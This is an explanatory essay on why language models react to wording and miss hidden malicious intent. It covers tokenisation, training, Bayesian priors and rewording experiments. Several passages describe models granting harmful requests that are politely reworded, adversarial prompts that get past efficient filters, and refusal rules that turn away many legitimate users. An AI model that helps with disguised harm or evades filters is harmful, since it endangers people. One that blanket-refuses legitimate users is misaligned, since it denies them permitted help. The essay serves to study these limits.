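# Why large language models react to phrasing and miss hidden malicious intent

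## How a language model turns text into an answer

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. The model builds a reply one piece at a time, adding each piece to the text before predicting the next. Developers first train the models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, and then train them to follow instructions and refuse some harmful requests.

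Researchers have extensively studied two weaknesses of these models. A model may answer the same question differently when it is worded differently, and it may help with a harmful project when the wording of the request hides the harm. Explanations of both weaknesses tend to cite the same features: the model processes text in fragments called tokens, it learned from internet text, and it learned by predicting the next token. How much these features explain depends on how the model turns a question into an answer.

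In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) trace what happens when someone types "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" into a chat window. The chat software first puts a standing instruction, called the system prompt, before the question. In this example, it is an instruction to give concise and correct answers. A fixed program called a tokeniser then cuts the combined text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. The network receives only these numbers, not the letters. The whole text becomes 29 numbers, and the last eight represent the question, from 15179 for "Who" to 69029 for a closing quotation mark and a question mark together.

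### Where tokens come from

Developers generate the vocabulary with an algorithm, often byte-pair encoding, a compression method from 1994 that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted to language. Translation systems of the time had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and no good way to handle other words. Byte-pair encoding builds unknown words from known parts. In the paper's toy example, a tokeniser that has learned from "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider" splits the new word "lower" into "low" and "er".

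The procedure starts with single characters as tokens. It finds the pair of adjacent tokens that occurs most often in a training text, joins the pair into a new token, and repeats this for as many rounds as the designer chooses. Jurafsky and Martin run it on a text of six words, "set new new renew reset renew". Each space, written ␣ below, belongs to the word after it, and the procedure never merges tokens from different words.

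| Round | Pair joined | Occurrences | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n + e | 4 | ne |
| 2 | ne + w | 4 | new |
| 3 | ␣ + r | 3 | ␣r |
| 4 | ␣r + e | 3 | ␣re |
| 5 | ␣ + new | 2 | ␣new |
| 6 | ␣re + new | 2 | ␣renew |

The tokeniser splits later text by applying these merges in the order it learned them. The word "renew" after a space therefore becomes a single token. Small changes in spelling, spacing or capitalisation produce different tokens. If a typist swaps two letters and writes "renwe", only the merges that build "␣re" still apply, and n, w and e remain separate tokens. If "new" opens a line, with no space before it, it becomes the token "new", which is a different vocabulary entry from "␣new". "New" with a capital splits into three single letters because the tokeniser learned to join a lowercase n to an e, but its training text contained no capital N.

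Commercial tokenisers do the same with tens of thousands of merges, and end up with vocabularies of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. They usually start from the 256 possible values of a byte, so they can encode any text. In the tokeniser of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Jurafsky and Martin find that "anyhow" after a space is one token, while "Anyhow" at the start of a sentence is two, "Any" and "how". As in the toy case, a typo can change how a word is split. *TokSuite* (2025), a study of how the choice of tokeniser affects models, gives the example of "doctor", which is a single token for the multilingual model mBERT but becomes "doc" and "tro" when mistyped as "doctro". *Say Anything but This* (2026) points out that "February" has different token numbers with and without a space before it, and so enters the network as different vectors.

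*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) lists ways of writing "strawberry", with and without capitals, a leading space or a leading punctuation mark, and counts 22 distinct tokens that GPT-4 uses for them. The vocabulary also has 11 entries for "apple". A model has to learn from its training text that the tokens for each word belong together. With enough text it can, but Rabe and colleagues object that this learning is inefficient. Splitting a word into different tokens therefore does not necessarily change the answer, and only experiments that vary just the split can show how much it contributes.

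### From tokens to probabilities

The network first converts each token number into an embedding, a list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers. Training adjusts these numbers so that tokens with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the list at every token position, and the updated list is the hidden state for that position at that layer.

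Up to this point, "Species" has the same embedding whether the sentence concerns Darwin or a zoo. Components called attention heads add the context. At each position, a head computes weights over that token and the earlier ones, and uses them to copy information forward. Jurafsky and Martin report work that found some heads matching relations linguists recognise, such as heads that link the object of a sentence to its verb and others that link a later mention of a person to an earlier one, as with "her" and "she". The model predicts the next token only from the last layer's hidden state at the final token, so that state must contain whatever the model will use from the question.

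The network turns this last hidden state into one raw score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. If uᵢ is the logit of token i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / τ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and τ is a setting called temperature, normally near 1. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to one. Jurafsky and Martin work this through for the text "So long and thanks for" with a vocabulary cut down to four words. Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" give probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

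The software still has to pick a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so identical input produces identical output, but the text is often dull and repetitive. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. A low temperature shifts probability toward the most likely tokens (at τ = 0.1, "all" rises to 0.95), and a high one makes the probabilities more equal (at τ = 10, the four words lie between 0.23 and 0.27). After the question about The Origin of Species, the likely first token is "Charles", or perhaps "The". The software appends the chosen token to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the model produces a special token that ends the response.

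At this last stage, a small change in wording can cause a larger change in the answer. In the four-word example, the logit of "all" is 0.3 higher than that of "the". If a rephrased prompt lowered the logit of "all" by 0.4 and left the others unchanged, greedy decoding would start with a different word, and the model would condition everything that followed on that word. With sampling, two runs on the same prompt can also differ, so a fair test of wording has to check whether answers to two phrasings differ by more than answers from two runs of one phrasing do.

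### What each stage of training rewards

Training sets the weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the layers compute. In the first and largest stage, pretraining, the model predicts each token of a huge body of text from the tokens before it. The penalty at each step is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In the four-word example, the penalty is about 0.82 if the next word is "all" and about 2.53 if it is "that". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a model that confidently predicts "the" after "to be or not to". The model receives a large penalty, and the update to its weights makes "be" more likely next time.

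Pretraining thus rewards a model for assigning high probability to whatever the writer wrote, even if it was false or malicious. The model learns to answer questions because web text contains many questions followed by answers. But a model that has only been pretrained often continues the text of a request instead of carrying it out. Jurafsky and Martin cite two early examples from OpenAI's GPT models. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model wrote a similar request about the theory of gravity. When asked to translate "The small dog" into French, it continued the sentence by saying that the dog crossed the road.

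Instruction tuning deals with this. Developers collect tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions with good responses and continue the next-token training on them, but count the penalty only on the response tokens. The closer the model's predictions for an instruction are to the example response, the lower the penalty. Some of the example responses are refusals. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce a refusal to explain how to obtain someone's social security number, on the ground that doing so without consent is illegal and unethical.

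Safety training, which comes later and teaches a model to refuse or limit harmful help, includes such examples and usually adds a stage called preference alignment. People or other models compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a training algorithm then makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. In one pair, a parent asks the assistant to impersonate them in a chat with a daughter who is home alone. The chosen response declines and suggests a babysitter, while the rejected one agrees and asks for the girl's name. Because the reward is relative, a chosen response only has to be better than the rejected one, and it can still be false. In another pair, the chosen response says that bottled foods in the United States, including ketchup, are called smoothies. Many recent models also go through a stage of reinforcement learning on tasks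 with checkable results, such as mathematics, where the reward depends on a correct answer.

A preference pair contains two responses to the same prompt, but both weaknesses concern what happens when the prompt changes. None of the objectives just described directly compares a model's answers to two wordings of a question, or its answers to two people who want the same thing for different reasons. A model may still learn to handle such cases properly by generalising from many separate examples, but the choice of examples then matters a great deal.

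### One sequence for all the text

The text in a conversation with an assistant comes from several sources. A company writes the system prompt, the user types a request and may paste in a contract, and the assistant may fetch a web page. Software joins all this text and encodes it "into a single token sequence" (*PLaMo 2 Technical Report*, 2025), which is the network's only input.

Marker tokens divide that sequence into messages. OpenAI (2025) documents the format for its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download. Token 200006 opens a message and is followed by the name of a role (system, developer, user, assistant or tool). Token 200008 marks the start of the content, and token 200007 closes the message. To get a reply, the software adds the opening of an assistant message to the end of the sequence, and the model continues the transcript from there.

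The application, rather than the model, normally assigns each piece of text its role, as OpenAI (2024) specifies in an earlier document on the intended behaviour of its models. When instructions conflict, the gpt-oss format ranks system text above developer text, and user text above the output of tools. Yet the same layers process every token, whatever its role, and a model follows the ranking only as far as it has been trained to. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes role markers as structural delimiters that a model learns to parse. They are also a matter of convention, and *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) notes that model families mark the same role with entirely different token sequences. The PLaMo developers had to decide whether a text that the user wants processed should count as the user's own message or as background, and they chose background. Separate tests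 are needed to show whether models reliably keep instructions apart from the material they process.

The single sequence helps with inferring a user's purpose because attention heads can in principle carry a clue forward to the answer from anywhere in it, including an earlier turn or a pasted document. Irrelevant context can also influence the answer this way. CSET observes that one odd instruction or misleading earlier message can affect a model's behaviour many turns later.

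### Two failures and three kinds of intent

Prompt sensitivity is a change in a model's output when a prompt's wording or format changes but its meaning does not. It counts as a failure when the answers differ in substance and by more than they would across repeated runs of the same prompt. In *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a study of automatic grading, adding up to two spaces before or after a prompt led a model to write very different documents. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025), which traces some errors to the way tokenisers split words, gives an example from textual entailment, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The model's wrong answer became right when "hide" replaced "bury". The added spaces don't change the prompt's meaning, but "bury" and "hide" differ slightly, and any experiment on rewording depends on someone's judgement that two sentences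 mean the same thing.

A model can have an ability and still answer wrongly when a question is phrased a certain way, so a wrong answer to one phrasing does not show that the ability is missing. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell et al., 2025) borrows a distinction from cognitive science between competence, the underlying ability, and performance, the behaviour that a particular test brings out.

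The other failure is to give the same help to two requests that differ only in purpose, one legitimate and one harmful, although the text contains enough information to tell them apart. This is the opposite of prompt sensitivity, because the output varies too little instead of too much. A model that ignored small differences in wording would give more consistent answers, but it would also miss the few words that reveal a harmful purpose. Both failures can occur together, as when a model refuses a harmful request and then grants a politer version with the same purpose.

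How serious it is to neglect a user's purpose depends on what the text contains. Suppose a user asks for help opening a locked car without the key. The intent is stated if the user adds that the car belongs to a neighbour and that they mean to steal it. It is implied if they ask how to do it at night without waking the owner, because a competent reader would suspect theft even though no sentence mentions it. It is absent from the text if they ask only how to open the car, a dual-use request that a locked-out driver and a thief could send in exactly the same words. A framing can also mislead, as when the thief claims to be a locksmith. "Hidden intent" covers every harmful purpose that the text leaves unstated or disguises, including those a careful reader could infer and those nobody could.

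When a user's intent leaves no evidence in the text, a model cannot detect it. The network computes probabilities from the token sequence, so if the driver and the thief send the same words after the same conversation, the probabilities are the same for both. A better tokeniser or better training data would not change that. The developer can choose a policy for everyone who sends those words, or the assistant can reply with a question about what the help is for, though a thief may lie. Jurafsky and Martin cite evidence that models avoid clarifying questions and make incorrect assumptions about what users want. When intent is stated or implied, the sequence does contain evidence of it. The popular criticism that models are "blind" to intent can then mean either that the hidden states contain no trace of the harm, or that they contain one and the model complies anyway.

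## What theory predicts about wording and intent

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, and several researchers have tried to derive the model's later weaknesses from this. They have derived predictions about wording that experiments can check. Theorists disagree about whether a model can learn anything about a writer's purpose from text. Probability theory also limits what any reader, human or machine, can infer about a sender from a message.

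### The bias towards probable answers

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) give the best-known derivation in *Embers of Autoregression*. They argue that autoregression, another name for next-token prediction, should leave traces even in tasks that have nothing to do with prediction, much as back pain in humans is a trace of ancestors who walked on four legs.

Whatever the task, a model tends to produce an answer that is probable given the prompt. Bayes' rule splits that probability into two factors:

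P(answer | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor, the likelihood, measures how well the prompt fits a candidate answer. The second, the prior, measures how common that answer is as a piece of text, whatever the prompt. (The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The missing constant is the same for every answer and doesn't affect their ranking.)

The prior should be irrelevant in some tasks, such as decoding rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet. Only one sentence fits a given ciphertext, so a perfect decoder would give every other sentence a likelihood of zero. A neural network's estimates are rarely that exact, so a few near misses keep some likelihood, and the prior then helps determine which sentence it chooses. Suppose the correct decoding is "Well, if they don't code, so be it", and an imperfect decoder finds that this fits the ciphertext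 20 times as well as the same sentence with "come" in place of "code". If the version with "come" is 100 times as common in text, the decoder favors the wrong sentence by five to one. McCoy and colleagues claim only that the model's task has this structure, not that the model computes the two factors separately.

The theory makes three main predictions about large language models. They should do worse on rare tasks than on common ones of equal difficulty. They should do better when the correct answer is probable text. They should also do better when the input is probable text, but this effect should be smaller, because the prior over answers matters whenever a model is uncertain, whereas a rare input hurts only if the task needs something the model had to learn from that particular input.

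The tests used eleven tasks and two OpenAI models from June 2023, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The probable sentences came from a news site. To make the improbable ones, the researchers replaced some of the words with unlikely ones and then shuffled the order. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

| Task | What varied | Accuracy, more probable case | Accuracy, less probable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | Answer | 51% | 13% |
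| Put reversed words back in order | Answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translate from Pig Latin | Answer | 83% | 28% |
| Form a word from the first or second letters of other words | Task (first letters are common) | 76% | 3% |
| Sort words from A to Z or from Z to A | Task (A to Z is common) | 80% | 32% |
| Encode into rot-13 | Input | 21% | 11% |
| Give a public figure's birthday | Input (how often web text names the person) | 99% | 23% |

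Some details make difficulty an unlikely explanation. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of one letter and 76% with a shift of three, which Julius Caesar used, but only 2% with a shift of two. Its accuracy was 82% when sorting numbers in ascending order and 80% in descending order, which web text mentions about equally often. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4 counted correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but 17% of the time when it was 29. The errors also had the predicted form. Given a ciphertext for "building a bridge of their owl", GPT-4 wrote "own" instead of "owl". With a rare shift, it sometimes produced an unrelated famous quotation, in one case the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy.

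There is evidence against the rival explanation that GPT-4 is bad at moving letters because it sees only tokens. It spelled 99.9% of a thousand single-token words correctly, and the researchers matched the replacement words to the originals in number of tokens. The evidence about frequency is weaker. OpenAI's training data are secret, so McCoy and colleagues counted tasks in public collections of web text, and nobody retrained a model with more examples of a rare cipher to see whether it improved. One result also goes against the counts, because rot-13 is by far the most common shift in the sample, but GPT-4 did better on shifts of one and three.

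McCoy and colleagues changed the wording of a prompt in two experiments. In the first, both models were better at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32 when an opening sentence mentioned that this converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. That fits the theory, because web text usually shows the formula in that setting. But an uninformative opening sentence, which stated only that the task was to return an answer based on an input, also helped, and McCoy and colleagues could not explain why. In the second, GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 46% of the time when they were written in digits and 17% when they were written as words in aLtErNaTiNg capitals. Such capitals make the text rarer but also change how the words split into tokens, so the lower accuracy could be due to either or both.

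The formula suggests that wording should matter most at the edge of a model's ability. Rewording a question changes the likelihood of each answer but not its prior. A small change makes no difference if the model has mastered the task, because one answer has nearly all the likelihood. It can change the response when the model has only half learned the task and several answers remain plausible. *Strategy-Induct* (2026), a study of automatically written instructions, offers some support. On a cipher with the rare shift of ten, new instructions clearly helped Llama 3.1 405B and hurt GPT-4o, which the study attributes to models being more sensitive to the prompt on this task.

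### What reasoning training changed

These accuracies are out of date, but the pattern partly survived later training. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, learned by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports o1's results on part of the same team's earlier test set. Its accuracy on rot-13 still depended on how probable the answer was, now ranging from 47% to 92%, but it scored about equally well on common tasks and their rare counterparts.

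That second result could just mean that the tasks had become too easy, so they made two of them harder. When every word in a list began with the letter i, o1 again sorted better from A to Z than from Z to A. With less probable sentences, it again decoded a shift of thirteen better than a shift of twelve. It formed words from first letters and from second letters almost perfectly (100% and 99.9%), but used far more reasoning tokens for second letters, which suggests that extra computation compensates for the bias rather than removing it.

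Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, measured the prior almost by itself. They gave three small open models random strings of letters and asked which of the 26 possible alphabet shifts had produced them. A random string is no evidence for one shift over another, so any steady preference must come from the model. All three models had such a preference, and it differed between them. The 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 put most of its probability around a single shift, perhaps because of Caesar's cipher. Large models may behave differently, but the result shows that a model can have such a preference with no support from the prompt.

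A strong prior can make a model respond too little to a prompt as well as too much. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested eleven models on well-known logic puzzles and on altered versions of them. The best models were nearly perfect on the originals but much worse on the altered versions, often because they repeated the original solution even though the new wording had changed the meaning. Prompts that asked for structured thinking helped but did not close the gap. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found a similarly marked gap between textbook probability exercises and counterintuitive ones, with significant differences between thinking settings.

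### The prompt as evidence about the task

A prompt also indicates what kind of text it belongs to. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, built a theory on this to explain why a model can pick up a task from a few examples. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 continued with "Polish", although nobody had told it that the task was to name nationalities. In their theory each document has a hidden "concept", such as the format of a short biography, which governs what tends to follow what. A good predictor has to infer the concept from the text so far and weight its predictions accordingly:

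P(output | prompt) = Σ P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

The sum runs over all concepts, though Xie and colleagues write it as an integral. They proved that as the number of examples in the prompt grows, the prediction becomes as good as if the model knew the concept. The proof assumes that a simple random process, called a hidden Markov model, generated the training documents, that the language model has learned their distribution exactly, and that the concept behind the prompt was among those in training. Each example must also supply enough evidence about the concept to outweigh the misleading evidence from the unnatural joins between examples. A biography seldom jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so such a jump is evidence against the biography concept.

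Small networks trained on an artificial corpus with five concepts behaved broadly as the theory predicts, and failed on concepts that the corpus lacked. Reordering the same four examples changed their accuracy by 10–40%, a sensitivity already known in GPT-3. The theorem describes the limit of many examples, so it gives no guarantee for four. According to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), later work relaxed several of the assumptions. However, most questions to a chatbot contain no examples, and for them the theory is at best a good analogy.

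The analogy does explain why a sensible predictor would react to phrasing. Suppose a text comes from either an exam or a casual forum. A question in formal English makes the exam 80% likely, and the same question in slang makes it 30% likely. If exam texts give the right answer 90% of the time and forum posts 50%, the predictor should give the right answer a probability of 82% after the formal version and 62% after the slang. Both figures correctly predict what a writer would put next. Two phrasings with the same meaning are different evidence about the source, and a model that ignored the difference would be worse at predicting text, which is what it was first trained to do. Later training has to teach the model to give the right answer in both cases.

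Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, applied this idea to much newer models. In one example, a user wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. Short distances usually go with walking in web text, and this association outweighs the less common one between a car wash and a car. Hu and colleagues prove that if the misleading association is sufficiently more frequent in training than the correct one, the wrong answer becomes more probable than the right one, even when the prompt contains the decisive fact. The basic theorem assumes that the rest of the prompt does not shift the balance between the two associations, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. A more general version lets the prompt shift the balance by a limited amount.

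On 500 everyday problems of this type, DeepSeek V3.2 erred 36.4% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 16.2%, GPT-5.2 8.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 3.6%. In another test, the models read a description that fitted two similar scientists, followed by one fact that ruled one out. With little thinking, Claude chose the wrong scientist in 23.9% of cases, and in 61% of those errors it had answered the two relevant factual questions correctly when asked them separately. More thinking cut Claude's error rate to 6.2%, but it barely helped GPT-5.2, and Gemini got slightly worse.

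Missing knowledge can't explain most of these errors, and a simple frequency effect may not either. If models simply tended to choose the more common name, they should have made more errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two, but they made fewer in every model setting. Hu and colleagues suspect narrower associations, such as one between a person and a particular award, but they could not inspect the training data and do not claim to have found the cause. The car wash case is closer to missed intent than to prompt sensitivity, because the prompt contains the words that should decide the answer, but a more common pattern outweighs them.

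### Competing phrasings and near-ties

The wording of the answer can matter as well as the wording of the question. A person taking a multiple-choice test compares the options, but a language model spreads its probability over every possible string. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) gives the example of a question about what someone who wants to submerge himself in water should use. The correct option is "whirlpool bath", but the model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", which means nearly the same and isn't on the list, so the wrong option "puddle" can score higher than the correct one. In another example, GPT-3 correctly ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" first if the correct option reads "U.S. of A.".

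Holtzman and colleagues proposed dividing an option's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral phrase such as "the answer is:". An option then scores well if the question makes it much more likely than usual, even if it is a rare string. For the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%, but lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, from 57.6% to 53.5%.

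Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when competition between synonyms can change a result. If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, all other strings share the remaining 0.10. Even if every one of them were a synonym of "puddle", the total for that meaning would reach only 0.45. In general, competition cannot change the result when the leftover probability is smaller than the gap between the two leading options. When the prompt gave instruction-tuned models the answer options and two worked examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of questions. Yet moving probability onto the listed options sometimes lowered accuracy, so competition cannot have been the main source of error. It is mostly a problem for researchers who score answers by their probability,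 because a chatbot that writes freely may use any correct phrase. It can still cause an error in free writing. If four correct openings have 15% each and a wrong one has 40%, greedy decoding picks the wrong one even though correct answers have 60% of the probability.

In the earlier example with "all" and "the", a small shift in one logit changed the word that greedy decoding picked. When the top two tokens are nearly tied, even a slight change in their probabilities can do this. If their logits differ by 0.1 and we ignore the rest of the vocabulary, their probabilities are 52.5% and 47.5%. A new wording that shifts the difference by 0.2 in favour of the second token swaps these probabilities, so greedy decoding picks a different token after a change of only five percentage points. Under sampling, the first token becomes only a little less frequent, and a tester would need many runs to notice.

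The longer the answer, the more chances two phrasings of a prompt have to lead to different tokens. Suppose the chance is 1% at each step and the steps are independent. Two answers of 500 tokens then agree throughout with probability 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so 99.3% of answers diverge somewhere, half of them within the first 69 tokens. With a 0.1% chance per step, 39% still diverge. Real steps are not independent, and the 1% is only an assumption, but the arithmetic shows why it means little that two long answers are not identical. Most divergences replace one acceptable word with another. They matter when the token commits the model to something, such as a "yes" or the first word of a refusal.

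### A pull towards insensitivity

One theoretical result seems to point the other way. In their 2024 paper *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin studied the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. They considered functions that take a string of zeros and ones and return a single value. A function's sensitivity at a given string is the number of positions where flipping the digit would change the result, and its average sensitivity is the mean over all strings. Parity, which returns whether the number of ones is odd, has the highest possible average because every flip changes the result. Hahn and Rofin proved that a transformer can compute very sensitive functions on long inputs only if its weights are so finely balanced that slight changes to them ruin the solution. Training seldom finds such solutions and favours functions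 that respond less to individual digits.

If this carries over to language, most small edits to a prompt should leave the answer unchanged, and training would be unlikely to produce a model whose answer changes with every comma. Models can still be sensitive to phrasing because the theorem concerns an average. A function may be steady on nearly all inputs and still change abruptly near a boundary, where two answers are almost tied. Bounding how far a particular rewording can move the output requires a separate analysis of what happens inside the network.

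The theorem also does not imply that a transformer must overlook the single word that reveals a harmful purpose. A crude detector might check for warning signs in the way a function checks whether a string of 20 binary digits contains any ones. That function's average sensitivity is about 0.00004, against 20 for parity, because most strings contain several ones, so flipping a single digit does not change the answer. Detectors of this kind are easy by Hahn and Rofin's measure, so any difficulty with intent must have another cause.

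### Whether text can teach a model about intent

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known argument that a system cannot learn meaning from text alone. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and the communicative intent behind it, which is what the speaker wants to achieve. That intent concerns something outside language. A system trained only on form, the words themselves, never observes the intent, so they argue that it cannot learn the relation.

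In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which replies tend to follow which messages, and eventually takes the place of one of the two people. It manages small talk well. Then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks what to do with a couple of sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, and the patterns in the earlier messages give it no way to work out what would help.

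In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), Jacob Andreas defended a more limited role for intent. Writers' beliefs and goals shape what they write. A corpus mixes the work of many writers who contradict one another, so a model can continue a particular document better if it infers what sort of person wrote it and what that person wanted. Andreas argued that models of the time sometimes formed approximate, partial representations of the writer, which then influenced the text they produced. This is close to Xie and colleagues' theory, with the writer's state of mind in place of the hidden concept.

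The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Bender and Koller deny that a model can learn full meaning from form alone. Andreas claims that a model can learn a statistical stand-in for a writer's goals, which may be enough for spotting a harmful request. A filter can detect words that go with theft without understanding what theft is like, and Bender and Koller's octopus is very good at finding such regularities. Their argument applies more strongly to new situations, where no earlier text links the words to the harm. It also concerns training on form alone, whereas today's assistants are further trained on human judgements of what is harmful. Researchers can probe these assistants' hidden states to test whether they represent a user's intent.

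Andreas's argument has its own limit, though, because next-token prediction rewards a model for inferring a goal only if the goal affects the text that follows. On a web forum, a question about opening a locked car may get much the same replies whether a stranded driver or a thief posted it, because the people replying cannot tell which one did. A model that learns to predict those replies gains little by telling the two apart. Pretraining should therefore teach a good deal about goals that show in what a writer goes on to say, but less about the hidden purposes of people who ask questions, and safety training would have to teach the rest.

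### Limits that apply to any reader

When the driver and the thief send the same words in the same context, the model computes the same probabilities for both, as the previous section explained. Filters also face a limit when malicious and legitimate messages only partly overlap. The share of malicious messages a filter refuses, minus the share of legitimate ones it refuses, cannot exceed the total variation distance between the two groups. This distance is 0 if both groups send the same messages at the same rates and 1 if they never send the same text. If it is 0.3, a filter that stops 80% of malicious messages must also refuse at least 50% of legitimate ones. A better model can approach this limit, but only more evidence, such as earlier turns in the conversation or the reply to a question, can raise it.

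Rarity makes the problem worse. Suppose that one sender in 1,000 is malicious and that malicious senders are five times as likely as others to use a certain phrasing. Bayes' rule in terms of odds gives

odds of malice = (1 / 999) × 5 ≈ 0.005

so the chance that someone who uses the phrasing is malicious is about 0.5%. In a population of a million senders, 1,000 are malicious. If 10% of them and 2% of the others use the phrasing, a rule that refuses it stops 100 malicious senders and turns away 19,980 legitimate ones, about 200 for each malicious one. The other 900 malicious senders get through.

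A model that helps in such a case may have noticed the weak clue and given it its proper weight. Refusing at a 0.5% chance of malice makes sense if preventing one harmful answer matters more than avoiding 200 needless refusals, which is plausible for a biological weapon and implausible for a locked car. If five independent clues each have the same ratio of five to one, however, the chance of malice rises to about 76%. A model that can combine hints from a whole conversation therefore has a large advantage over one that judges each phrase separately.

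All this assumes that the reader starts from the right base rate, and models may not. Cheng and colleagues also tested models with questions about people in short stories that did not contain the answer, so the correct reply was that one cannot know. On questions about age, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model gave that reply little probability and favoured the stereotype. If a model uses stereotypes in the same way to fill gaps about a user's purpose, it will treat the wrong people as suspicious.

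The last theoretical limit applies to prompt filters, the separate programs that many developers use to screen prompts with less computation than the model needs. In their 2025 paper *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Sarah Ball and colleagues proved that there are language models that no efficient filter can protect. For these models, someone can easily produce prompts that lead to harmful output but that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones. The proof requires the filter to have much less computing power than the model. It also rests on unproved assumptions that certain problems have no fast solution, of the kind that underlie modern cryptography.

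The theorem establishes that such models exist, but not that every commercial model is one of them. It concerns prompts that an adversary designs to get past the filter. It does not apply to a thief who types an ordinary sentence, or to a filter with as much computing power as the model behind it. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety cannot depend on outside filters alone and that the judgement of what is harmful has to be part of the model. The theorem does not establish how well a model can make that judgement.

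## Experiments that reword the prompt and score the answer

The standard way to measure how often a change of wording changes a model's answer is to take questions with known answers, put each one to the model in several versions that should all have the same answer, and score each version separately. Researchers vary the wording of the instructions, the punctuation, the layout or the order of the parts. Some add typos, which also change how words split into tokens and so test two things at once. If the versions mean the same thing and the scoring is fair, the scores can differ only because of the prompt's form or chance.

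Many studies report the spread, which is the accuracy with the best version minus the accuracy with the worst. The spread is easy to understand, but it grows with the number of versions. If every version is equally good and the scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the expected spread is about 3.1 points with 10 versions and 4.1 points with 30. The standard deviation across versions doesn't grow like this, so it is better for comparing studies.

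### From formats to a single character

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts that contained a few solved examples. One format might introduce a question with "Question:" and label the options A) and B), while another uses "QUESTION-" and the labels 1. and 2. In the most extreme case, the accuracy of Llama 2 13B differed by 76 points between formats. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning did not remove the sensitivity. A format that suited one model was only slightly more likely to suit another, so a test that compares two models in a single format may partly measure which model the format suits better.

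Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed even less. Benchmarks often place several solved examples before the question, with a character separating them. The researchers tried 30 symbols as the separator, including commas, hash signs and question marks, and kept the examples and questions the same. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in dozens of subjects, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst separators was 18.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29.4 for Gemma 2 9B. They could make any of the three models rank first by choosing the separator. Llama 3.1 70B was more accurate than the 8B version but no less sensitive to the separator. On a test of common sense, the gap was 40 points for the 70B model and 29.1 for the 8B.

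GPT-4o had the widest spread on MMLU, with accuracy varying by 45.6 points depending on which symbol separated the examples in the prompt. It scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?", and averaged 69.3% over all 30 symbols. The question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance, so most separators lowered accuracy far less than the spread suggests. When Su and colleagues named the separator in the prompt, Qwen's accuracy rose by 14.2 points, perhaps because the model had had trouble telling where one example ended and the next began. Most people who ask a chatbot a question give no examples, so this problem doesn't affect them.

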